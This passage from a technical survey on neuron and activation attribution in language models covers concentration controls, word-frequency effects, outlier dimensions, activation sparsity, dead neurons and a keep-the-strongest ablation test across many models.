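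A random rotation control handles this automatically. We apply the same random rotation to every prompt's score vector, then repeat the averaging and measurement as before. Elhage and colleagues used a rotation to study activations in the residual stream, measuring their kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are unusually large. For values with a mean near zero, kurtosis equals n divided by the participation ratio. They found a kurtosis far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 in the rotated ones.

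This control shows whether concentration is tied to the chosen axes, but not why. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the optimiser was the cause. They also trained a model in which every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through a different random rotation. The unusually large coordinates almost disappeared, but the model performed as well as the original, so its performance evidently didn't depend on having large values aligned with particular axes.

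Running the same measurement on an untrained copy of the model, with random weights, shows how much concentration the architecture produces by itself. This baseline includes the effects of zeros from the nonlinearity, the product in the gate and the multiplication of gradient by activation, without assuming anything about their distributions. If the trained model's scores are no more concentrated than the untrained model's, there is no reason to attribute the concentration to learning. If they are more concentrated, the cause could still be the large coordinates or unequal scales that training creates, because the untrained model has neither.

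Shuffling the targets tests whether concentration depends on the prediction. For each prompt, we keep the text and the activations but compute the gradient for a target token taken from another prompt. Each token is still a target as often as before, which matters if common words have more concentrated gradients. If the scores are just as concentrated after shuffling, the cause is probably the model's fixed weights or a few large activations. We should also check whether the same units remain at the top, since the scores could be equally concentrated on different units.

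The result depends on which output is differentiated. The gradient of a log probability depends on the probabilities of all the tokens, so the gradient for a shuffled target still partly reflects the real prediction. Differentiating only the target's logit avoids this at the last layer.

Numerical noise needs its own control, because it can make concentrated scores look widely spread. Suppose one unit in a layer of 14,336 has a true score of 1 and all the others have true scores of 0. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score raises the effective number from 1 to about 5,500. The participation ratio rises only to about 6, because it gives small values little weight.

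*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured the noise in a model's loss with a sham perturbation, a change no larger than a rounding error, which altered the loss by about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The median effect of ablating a single MLP neuron was about a quarter of that, 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, and rankings of neurons from separate parts of the data did not agree. Gradients avoid one source of this noise because they don't require subtracting two nearly equal losses, but they can still contain rounding errors. Repeating the measurement on two halves of the data is a simple way to check whether the scores are stable.

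The same study compared how concentrated the scores were in four models but drew no conclusion, because the models differed in size and noise dominated the results for two of them. Researchers comparing models should match their sizes where possible, and otherwise report each model's concentration relative to its own controls.

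## How concentration changes as a language model trains

The standard training objective rewards accurate predictions regardless of how many units the model uses to make them, so any concentration in a trained model is a by-product. In the first study to measure concentration, Saphra and Lopez found that it varied with word frequency, but in opposite ways for activations and gradients.

### Word frequency in an LSTM

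Saphra and Lopez trained an LSTM with two layers of 200 units on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. At each position, the model reads an input word and predicts a target word. They computed the norm ratio of the activations and of the gradients, averaged each ratio over the occurrences of each word, and correlated the averages with word frequency. They did this separately for words as inputs and as targets.

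Frequent target words had concentrated gradients but dispersed activations at the top layer. When the next word was "the", for example, the output tended to be sensitive to relatively few of the top layer's units, although many units in that layer were active. Frequent input words had concentrated activations in the lower layers.

Gradients were also more concentrated for function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than for content words, such as nouns and verbs. Function words are much more common, so Saphra and Lopez repeated the comparison on samples of 120 words per class, matched for frequency. The difference remained, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

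They tested and rejected two simpler explanations for the concentrated gradients. One was that frequent words have smaller gradients overall, but that wouldn't affect the norm ratio, which doesn't depend on a gradient's overall size.

The other was that the gradients are already concentrated at the softmax, before they reach the hidden units. The gradient of log p(y) with respect to the logits is 1 − p(y) for the target and −p(v) for every other word v. If q_v is word v's share of the probability that the target doesn't get, then:

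norm ratio at the softmax = ½ √(1 + Σ q_v²)

The ratio is 0.71 if the target has a single competitor and approaches 0.5 if it has thousands of equal ones, so the effective number of logits is always between 2 and 4. This number can't vary much between words, which supports Saphra and Lopez's conclusion.

### Output weights or reliance on few units

Both rejected explanations leave out the output matrix, which lies between the top layer and the logits. The gradient at the top layer points along w_y − m, the target's output vector minus the weighted mean of its competitors' vectors. If the output vectors of frequent words have a few large entries, the gradients for those words will be concentrated regardless of how the model used the context.

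Training could easily leave rare words with widely spread output vectors. Each training step changes the output vector of a word v in proportion to 1 − p(v) if v is the target and −p(v) if it isn't, where p(v) is the probability the model gives v. A rare word is seldom the target and usually has a tiny p(v), so its vector may stay close to its random starting values, which are widely spread.

Suppose each word's output vector has 200 entries of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training then adds 1.0 to each of five entries in a frequent word's vector, but only 0.1 to each of five entries in a rare word's. The effective number is about 60 for the frequent word and 127 for the rare one, the same as for pure noise. In this example, the gradients for frequent words would be more concentrated only because training has moved their vectors further from the noise.

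The layers where the two correlations appear fit this account. Target frequency correlates with gradient concentration at the top layer, next to the output vectors, and input frequency correlates with activation concentration in the lower layers, next to the vectors that represent the input words. The matched samples don't rule this account out, because function words could have differently shaped output vectors from content words of the same frequency.

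A simple control would distinguish the two readings. If we differentiate a word's logit instead of its log probability, the top-layer gradient is exactly w_y, the word's row of the output matrix, whatever the context. We could therefore compute the norm ratio of every row and correlate it with word frequency without running the model. If this correlation were as strong as the original one, the shape of the output weights would be enough to explain the original correlation. If it were much weaker, the contexts in which frequent words occur would have to contribute. The shuffled-target control from the previous section tests the same thing with the original log-probability gradients.

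The model may rely on few units even if the output weights explain the gradients, because a few large output weights give a few units a large influence on the logit if those units are active. Resample ablation, which replaces the units' activations with their values from other contexts, would show whether they carry information about the context.

### Frequent words in transformers

No one appears to have published a repeat of Saphra and Lopez's measurement on a transformer. The closest evidence comes from *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025), which studied extreme coordinates in the last layers of eight models. The paper defines an outlier dimension as a coordinate whose typical value is among the largest 1% across all coordinates and inputs. Unlike massive activations, these coordinates are large on at least half of all inputs.

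In Pythia-12B, 36 of the 5,120 coordinates in the last layer are outlier dimensions. Setting them to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random coordinates changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points. The model also predicted a wider variety of tokens without the outlier dimensions. When all the other coordinates were set to zero instead, it predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages and was right 4.7% of the time.

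These coordinates favour frequent tokens because those tokens tend to have larger values in the outlier dimensions of the output matrix. For the tokens they favour most, such as "the", the 36 coordinates add about as much to the logit as the other 5,084 combined. They add about 5 to the logit of "the" whether the model predicts "the" or "States". The model predicts "States" only when the other coordinates outweigh this nearly constant advantage for common words.

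Both readings of Saphra and Lopez's result are therefore partly right for a model like this one. The output weights of frequent tokens have a special shape, and predictions of those tokens depend on a small set of coordinates. But these coordinates carry little information about the context and act almost as a fixed bias. Replacing them with their averages should therefore do much less damage than setting them to zero, as Macocco and colleagues did. Macocco and colleagues didn't measure gradients, so we don't know whether frequent targets have concentrated gradients in these models.

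Five of the eight models showed this link with frequency. In Stable-12B, the outlier dimensions didn't favour any particular token, but setting them to zero harmed the model's predictions. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, they contributed almost nothing to the logits, and setting them to zero barely affected accuracy. These two models show that a dimension can have large activations in the last layer and still have little influence on the prediction.

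Outlier dimensions, too, depend on the choice of axes, because a rotated copy of Pythia-12B could make the same predictions without having any. The copy's final vector would still have a large, nearly constant component that points towards the output vectors of frequent tokens.

Results on input tokens are closer to Saphra and Lopez's finding about the lower layers. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) studied BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. It reports that the effect of the hidden layers' extreme coordinates on the geometry of the hidden states varies with token frequency, especially in earlier layers. According to Macocco and colleagues, the study also found that more frequent input tokens had larger activations in these coordinates, and that this link weakened in later layers.

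### When the frequency units appear

Macocco and colleagues repeated their ablation on checkpoints, copies of Pythia-12B saved during training.

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy with outliers set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% |
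| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| Final | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |

At step 500 the model already over-predicts common words such as "the", "that" and "and", although it does not yet have special dimensions for doing so. It has only one outlier dimension, and removing it has no effect.

The number of outlier dimensions is also a poor measure of how much the model relies on them. Among the checkpoints shown, the number peaks at step 4,000, when removing these dimensions lowers accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. By step 64,000 there are about half as many, but removing them lowers accuracy by 5.4 points.

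Other models learn frequencies in a similar order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) analyses more than 1,400 checkpoints, some from non-transformer architectures. A word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level behaviour. As training continues, the models' predictions come to match the statistics of longer and longer word sequences.

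Frequency is therefore closely tied to predictability, and a correlation with one could reflect the other. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) suggests that predictability matters apart from frequency. It examines a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty on active neurons. The input tokens with the fewest active neurons were often pieces of web links, such as "doi" and "nih", or of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn". These tokens aren't especially common, but the token that follows them is easy to guess. The penalty makes inactive neurons more likely, so the pattern may be weaker in an ordinary model.

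### Neurons for common and rare tokens

Individual MLP neurons can also shift predictions towards common or rare tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M. They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured how much the loss changed. Then they adjusted the new logits to remove any shift towards common or rare tokens, and measured the loss again. If a neuron's effect largely disappeared after this adjustment, it had worked mainly by changing the balance between common and rare tokens, and they called it a token frequency neuron.

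These neurons help control the model's confidence. When Pythia-410M is uncertain, its predictions tend to move closer to the frequencies of tokens in its training data. One neuron, number 417 in layer 23, pushes predictions in that direction when its activation rises, by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer from this that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

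We can work out the gradient of an idealised token frequency neuron. Suppose that raising its activation by one changes each token's logit by c times the logarithm of the token's frequency, f(v). The gradient of the target's log probability with respect to the neuron is then:

c × (f(y) − Σ p(v) f(v))

The neuron's gradient is c times the target's log frequency minus the average log frequency that the model predicts. If that average is −6, a word that makes up 5% of the text (log frequency −3) has a gradient of 3c, and a word that occurs once in a million tokens (log frequency −13.8) has a gradient of −7.8c. The gradient is therefore larger in magnitude for the rare word, the opposite of what we'd expect if only frequent words had large gradients on special units.

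Ablation studies have also found neurons that are especially influential for rare tokens. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced the activations of last-layer neurons with their means, one neuron at a time, in Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes. They ranked the neurons by the average absolute change in loss. Across most of the influential neurons, influence fell roughly as a power law, with influence proportional to k^(−κ) at rank k. For rare tokens, however, about 1% of neurons had more influence than the power law predicted, forming what they call a plateau, which did not appear for common tokens.

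The plateau develops gradually. In *Emergent Specialization* (2025), the same three researchers followed Pythia-410M through training. At early checkpoints, a single power law fitted all the influential neurons, but the top-ranked ones later rose increasingly far above that curve. By the end of training, 1.7% of neurons were on the plateau, and 87.4% were in a long tail with almost no influence. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports that the plateau neurons are largely inactive when the model processes common tokens.

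This could still be consistent with Saphra and Lopez, even though rare tokens now seem to be the ones that rely on a few special units, because a distribution with a plateau can be less concentrated than one without. In a layer of 4,096 neurons whose influence follows a power law with κ = 1, the effective number is about 48. Doubling the influence of the top 1% to create a plateau reduces it to about 27, but a slightly steeper power law, with κ = 1.2 and no plateau, gives about 16. Influence could therefore be more concentrated for common tokens, and comparing the norm ratios would show whether it is.

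The two results also describe different things, because Saphra and Lopez measured concentration at each position and then averaged, whereas Liu, Wang and Li averaged each neuron's effect over many tokens before ranking them. Liu, Wang and Li's method therefore finds neurons that matter for many rare tokens at once. Token frequency neurons would fit that description, because they shift the logits of all rare tokens together. It would be useful to check whether the neurons found by this method overlap with token frequency neurons.

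Liu, Wang and Li also define common tokens as all those above the 15th percentile of frequency, which includes many words that would count as fairly rare in Saphra and Lopez's correlation.

### Activations become sparser in training

Many MLP neurons in a trained ReLU model output exactly zero on a given token, so researchers often measure sparsity by counting the non-zero ones. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reports that only 3.0% of activations are non-zero in the language model T5-Base, and that the percentage is lower in larger transformers. Randomly initialised ReLU neurons would be non-zero about half the time, so training accounts for most of this sparsity.

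Sparsity also seems to increase with more training. *Sparsing Law* (2024) fits a curve to the share of active neurons in one ReLU model trained on about 800 billion tokens, and estimates that the share of inactive neurons would level off at 93.5% with unlimited data.

The level of sparsity can settle while the set of active neurons is still changing. *Exploring the Benefit of Activation Sparsity in Pre-training* (2024) saved models of about 100 million parameters every 4,000 steps. The share of activations that were zero stabilised at around 0.9. Early on, consecutive checkpoints had different patterns of active neurons, and their similarity rose to about 0.9 only after 50,000 steps. Even late in training, checkpoints far apart had dissimilar patterns. A constant concentration score during training is therefore no evidence that the model keeps relying on the same units.

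Counts for single tokens also can't show whether different tokens use the same neurons. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) therefore separately counts the neurons that are active on a given token, anywhere in a passage, and anywhere in a batch of passages. If each token activates 3% of neurons but a batch activates nearly all of them, the model has many specialised neurons and few that are always off.

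Residual vectors may follow a different pattern. Jin and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes from scratch to see when the link between task difficulty and concentration arises. Harder inputs produced more concentrated final vectors only in the largest model, which had 32 layers. In an 8-layer model with 20 million parameters, the largest 10% of values accounted for 42.1%, 42.0% and 42.3% of the sum of squares for easy, medium and hard inputs. Those shares are slightly below the 44% expected from a random Gaussian vector, so the small model's final vectors weren't concentrated by this measure.

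This is the opposite of the result for "doesn" and "nih", where easy predictions had the fewest active neurons. But the measurements are of different vectors, and the residual stream's axes are partly arbitrary. There is no good reason to expect a single rule linking difficulty or frequency to concentration throughout a model.

### Flat minima as a cause of sparsity

*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) argues that gradient sparsity causes activation sparsity. "Gradient sparsity" here means that the slope of the nonlinearity is zero for most neurons. The paper also defines "effective gradient sparsity", which concerns the gradient with respect to a neuron's input, before the nonlinearity. Saphra and Lopez instead measured gradients with respect to a unit's output. These quantities can be very different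 in a ReLU layer with three neurons.

| Quantity | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input to the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Activation | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slope of the ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient with respect to the activation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient with respect to the input | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

For ReLU, the slope is zero exactly where the activation is zero, so the two kinds of sparsity coincide. But the gradient with respect to the activations is perfectly even, so Peng and colleagues' theory can't explain why that gradient would be concentrated.

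The theory starts from evidence that training tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Peng and colleagues measure flatness by summing the curvature of the loss with respect to each weight. They show that, for a model trained with the usual next-token loss, this sum approximately equals the average squared length of the weight gradient over the training examples. The approximation requires the model's probabilities to match those in the data.

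For one token, the gradient for the first weight matrix of an MLP block is the outer product of η, the gradient with respect to the neurons' inputs, and x, the block's input. Its squared length is therefore:

‖η‖² × ‖x‖²

Layer normalisation stops x from shrinking towards zero, so a flatter minimum needs a smaller η. In a ReLU layer, η is zero for every inactive neuron, which gives:

average ‖η‖² = (average number of active neurons) × (average squared gradient of an active neuron)

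Turning neurons off is one way to reduce this product. For example, if 100 active neurons each have a squared gradient of 0.04, the total is 4, and turning off half of them reduces it to 2.

The model could also reduce the product by shrinking the gradients or by keeping only neurons with small gradients active. Peng and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it does either. Weights tend to grow during training, and in the vision transformers they examined, the gradients grew too and active neurons didn't have unusually small gradients. These are observations about particular models, so they support the theory but don't prove it in general.

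The proof that relies on layer normalisation applies only to networks in which a single token updates each weight matrix. For transformers, where many tokens share the same weights, Peng and colleagues assume that training includes random noise, for example from switching off random units (dropout) or randomly changing the weights. Their argument is also weaker for models like Llama, because their activation function, SiLU, has a slope of exactly zero at only one point.

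They tested the central idea with unusual nonlinearities whose slope could be zero while the output was not. Training produced many zero slopes but dense activations, which is good evidence that training was reducing the slopes rather than the activations themselves. They also changed the nonlinearity and added bias terms in T5-Base and a vision transformer, which made the models about 50% sparser during training than the standard versions.

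Their theory doesn't include word frequency or explain how activations can be dispersed while gradients are concentrated. Saphra and Lopez's result doesn't contradict the theory, though, because LSTM units use smooth functions that rarely produce exact zeros.

### Shallow and deep layers

Concentration may also depend on depth. In *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) scored the weights of Llama-2-7B instead of its units. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the most likely next token's logit with respect to that weight, and took the absolute value of the product. They averaged these scores over 64 examples from one dataset and counted the weights in each layer that scored above 0.00002.

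On five task-specific datasets, such as programming and yes-or-no questions, few weights passed the threshold in the first layer, many did in the other shallow layers, and fewer did in the deep layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model uses its shallow layers densely and its deep layers sparsely when all the inputs come from one domain.

However, a count above a fixed threshold doesn't measure concentration, because it depends on how large the scores are overall. With a threshold of 2, a layer with scores of 3, 3 and 3 has three important weights, while a layer with scores of 1, 1 and 1 has none, although both are perfectly even. The architecture could make scores smaller in deep layers, because an MLP weight in the last layer can affect the final prediction only through the final position, while weights in earlier layers can affect it through every position. Comparing each layer's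 norm ratio with that of an untrained model would show how much of the pattern remains.

For more varied text, from web pages and Wikipedia, more weights passed the threshold in the deep layers, probably because the scores were averaged over examples that use different weights. In layers 20 to 30, the average cosine similarity between the score vectors of two programming problems was 0.72 (1 would mean they were proportional), compared with 0.14 for two web passages. The scores for each web passage could still be concentrated.

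Wang and colleagues then used their counts to decide how many weights to remove from each layer, keeping more in layers 3 to 17. With half of all weights removed, the models predicted Wikipedia text better than when the same share was removed from every layer. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.46 to 6.39 for Llama-2-7B and from 9.06 to 8.69 for Llama-3-8B. The gains suggest that the counts are somewhat useful for identifying which layers matter, but most were small, and results on question-answering tasks were mixed.

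This kind of pruning harmed Llama-3-8B much more than Llama-2-7B. Removing half of the weights in each layer raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 5.54 to 9.06 and Llama-2-7B's from 5.12 to 6.46. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B's much longer training, on 15 trillion tokens, concentrated its abilities in specific weights. But if a model relied on fewer weights, removing the least important half should do less damage. The larger loss fits at least as well with the opposite explanation, that longer training led the model to use more of its weights.

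## Ranking units by activation strength

Ranking units by activation strength doesn't require a backward pass or a choice of output quantity. The drawback is that the ranking is the same whichever prediction we want to explain. Researchers mostly apply activation scores to MLP neurons, often to find out how many they can remove before the model's predictions get worse.

### Three activation scores

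The simplest score is a neuron's absolute activation, |h|. *SelectInfer* (2026), which describes a way to run language models on users' own devices without loading every neuron, measures a neuron's importance by summing this score over all the tokens in a dataset. By this measure, a neuron with an activation of 0.5 on each of 1,000 tokens is as important as one with an activation of 50 on ten tokens and zero on the rest.

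The second score multiplies |h| by the length of the neuron's output vector, which corrects for the arbitrary scale of gated neurons.

The standardised activation compares a neuron's activation with its usual values:

z = (h − average of h) / (standard deviation of h)

Standardising activations corrects for neurons that are strongly active on almost every input. It also removes the arbitrary scale, because rescaling a neuron changes its deviation from the average and its standard deviation by the same factor. It can also pick out a neuron that is unexpectedly off. If a neuron has an average activation of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its standardised activation is −3 when it is off, while |h| is zero, whether or not the output vector is included.

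Three invented neurons show how much the choice of score can matter.

| Neuron | Activation | Average | Standard deviation | Length of output vector | Absolute activation | Activation times output length | Standardised activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4 |

P is the most active neuron, but it is no more active than usual. Q changes the residual stream the most. R's activation is far above its usual level, but the vector it adds is only a thirtieth as long as Q's, so standardising activations can overrate neurons that change the residual stream little. For a related reason, Cammarata is wary of putting all neurons on a common scale and prefers to rely on the range of activations that each neuron learned.

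### What the scores leave out

None of these corrections takes the prediction into account. The activation of a neuron in layer 5 is computed before layer 6 runs, and its average, its standard deviation and the length of the neuron's output vector are the same for every prompt, so the score can't depend on what later layers do with the neuron's output.

Even in the last layer, the length of a unit's output vector doesn't indicate its direction. The invented three-token model used earlier had output vectors (1, 1) for "are", (−1, 1) for "is" and (1, −1) for "were". Suppose one last-layer neuron adds (0, 2) to the final hidden vector and another adds (0.5, 0).

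| Vector added | Length | Change in "are" minus "is" | Change in "are" minus "were" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron with the longer vector strongly affects the choice between "are" and "were", but has no effect on the choice between "are" and "is". Activation times output length ranks it first for both choices, while a gradient would give it a score of zero for the second. In Shilov and colleagues' search for groups of neurons, all three activation scores performed about equally badly compared with gradient times activation, so the corrections don't seem to make up for the missing information.

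*Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) reports that average absolute activation is low in the first layers and rises with depth. A single ranking by |h| across the whole model would therefore consist largely of neurons from deep layers. Within each layer, the average differed little between texts on different subjects, so information about the subject is more likely to lie in which neurons are active than in how active the layer is overall.

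Ranking neurons separately within each layer avoids the bias towards deep layers, but taking the same number from every layer assumes that every layer matters equally, which may be just as wrong.

### The keep-the-strongest test

The keep-the-strongest test measures how well a model works with only its most active neurons. It has four steps:

1. Run the unmodified model on a collection of text and record its loss, the average of −log p for the tokens that actually came next.
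2. Run the model again. At each token in the first layer, rank the neurons by absolute activation, keep the top k and set the rest to zero.
3. Pass the result on to the next layer and do the same there, continuing to the last layer.
4. Compare the new loss with the original.

The set of surviving neurons differs from token to token. Because the test removes neurons in every layer, removals in earlier layers also alter the inputs to later ones. Researchers can either choose k and measure the rise in loss, or choose the largest acceptable rise and look for the smallest k that keeps the loss within that limit.

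If the loss barely rises, the k strongest neurons together are enough to preserve most of the model's average performance. The model may need fewer than k, because a better ranking might get the same loss with fewer neurons, and some tokens might need far fewer than others. Spoofing caused by the zeros may also account for part of the rise in loss. The smallest acceptable k is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of neurons needed than to an estimate of it.

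A small rise in loss doesn't show that the removed neurons did nothing. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong, so a model could still get a fact right without several of the neurons that normally contribute to it.

Szatkowski and colleagues let the number of neurons vary in their version of the test, and measured accuracy on nine tasks instead of loss. They tried removing values at several points in the MLP block of Gemma 3 models, including the block's input and the two factors of the gated product. The models tolerated the most removal in the product itself, which is where we read MLP neurons. How much they tolerated varied considerably between tasks, so a single percentage can't describe a whole model. It was generally higher on tasks where the model was more accurate before removal.

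### Small shares and large numbers

Tigges and colleagues applied the test to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

In each layer, the experts that the router chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320, set the other 92.2% to zero and left the shared expert untouched. This caused the 2.9% rise in loss mentioned earlier.

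They also found that the strongest activations are the easiest to describe. An AI agent wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In the range where neurons are most active, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation. Weaker activations often seem to occur on text loosely related to what activates the neuron strongly. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

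All the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six are mixture-of-experts models, and 17 are dense, meaning every token goes through the whole MLP block. The study measures how many neurons each model has to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

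| Dense family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token, smallest to largest model | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, from about 37,000 to about 1.33 million. The number needed therefore grows about 20-fold. It also grows between two mixture-of-experts models in the Granite family, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

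The result for the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied at Goodfire, an interpretability company, depends on which neurons we count. Their figure of 7.8% kept leaves out the shared expert, all of whose neurons stay on. Including it raises the share to about 18%, according to inneratom-ai, which implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons in each layer, since (320 + 500)/(4,096 + 500) is 17.8%. If we rank the shared expert's neurons with the others and remove the weakest of them too, the model needs 12%, or about 550 neurons per layer. That is still well below the 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model, but the two models differ in more than size, and the router has already excluded most of the Qwen model's experts before we count.

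Both studies can therefore be right. Most activations in Tigges and colleagues' model are weak enough to remove with little loss of average performance, and in the 23-model study, the removable share was generally larger in larger models. A large removable share helps someone who wants to skip unnecessary computation, but someone who wants to list the neurons behind a prediction would still have 286,000 of them, far too many to inspect by hand. Neither figure tests Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, since a model could need thousands of neurons with simple, understandable roles.

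Mixture-of-experts models may also be a special case. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models, especially when the router uses a smaller share of the experts. However, some of this selectivity could come from the router. For example, if it sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons rarely receive other text, such as recipes, that they might also respond to.

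The 23-model study tested this explanation in two mixture-of-experts models. It replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of the selectivity in those models seems to come from grouping the tokens. The study did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not hold for that model.

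### What a small rise in average loss can hide

A 2.9% rise in average loss can come from a small change in every prediction or a large change in a few. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.0 over 1,000 predictions, so a rise of 2.9% is 0.058. If every prediction's loss rises by 0.058, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6%. But the average rises by the same amount if the loss rises by 5.8 on each of ten predictions and doesn't change on the other 990. In those ten cases, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 330, for example from 0.9 to 0.003.

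An important effect on a few tokens could barely change the average loss. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". When they set these neurons to zero on prompts ending in "an", the median KL divergence from the original prediction was 4.99. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. If "an" makes up 0.3% of all tokens and the loss on the token after it rises by 5, the average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.015, which is 0.75% of a loss of 2.0 and well within the 2.9% limit. The keep-the-strongest test might keep these neurons, but if it removed them, this would not be apparent from the average loss.

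Small changes in average loss can also represent a large difference in ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, notes that inserting a sparse autoencoder into a model usually reduces its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, although the loss may rise by only a fraction of a unit. He adds that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvements become harder as the loss falls.

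The same reasoning applies to the 2.9% limit. Suppose a model's loss is 1.7 plus a term that shrinks in proportion to compute to the power of −0.15, and that the loss is now 2.0. A 2.9% rise brings the loss to 2.058, which increases the part that training can reduce from 0.3 to 0.358. A model trained with less than a third of the compute would reach that loss. The exact fraction depends on the invented numbers, but a rise of "only 2.9%" is not enough to conclude that the removed activations are unimportant.

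Setting the limit as a percentage of the loss also complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. A limit of 2.9% allows a rise of 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2.0. Larger models usually have lower losses, so their limit is stricter in absolute terms, which may partly explain why they need more neurons. A limit based on equivalent training compute would be fairer but would require a reliable scaling curve for each model family.

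### Dead neurons

Some neurons in older models were never active. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied the OPT family, whose models have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. The researchers ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, legal texts and computer code, and classified a neuron as dead if it was zero on every token.

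In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their other neurons were active less often. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron they call dead might respond to something too rare to appear in their data.

"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" suggests that early layers deal mostly with simple patterns, such as particular words, and that these are few enough for a large model to dedicate neurons to some of them. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model had 5,351 neurons that were active almost only on a small set of tokens, usually variants of one word. One neuron, for example, responded to "weather" with and without a capital letter. It promoted "patterns" and "conditions" as the next word and suppressed "weather" itself. More than 80%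 of these neurons suppressed the tokens that activated them.

Other neurons responded to a token's position in the text, largely regardless of the text's content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered every possible position. A neuron can therefore be active on a prompt for reasons unrelated to what the prompt is about.

Dead neurons lower the share of a layer's neurons that a model needs without changing the number it needs. This could explain some of the fall in the share with model size, if the larger models in the 23-model study have more neurons that do almost nothing. Gemma 3 doesn't use ReLU, so its neurons are rarely exactly zero, but neurons that always stay close to zero would have the same effect. Reporting the number of neurons needed as well as the share avoids this problem.

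### Models trained for sparse activations

Some newer models are designed or trained in ways that make a large proportion of their activations exactly zero. One such design squares the output of a ReLU, which leaves the zeros in place. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that in a 162-million-parameter model of this kind, about half the activations were zero at the start of training, and the share quickly rose to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, which combines attention and MLP blocks with Mamba layers, an average of 92.7% were zero, and none of the 256 batches of text averaged below 91.8%.

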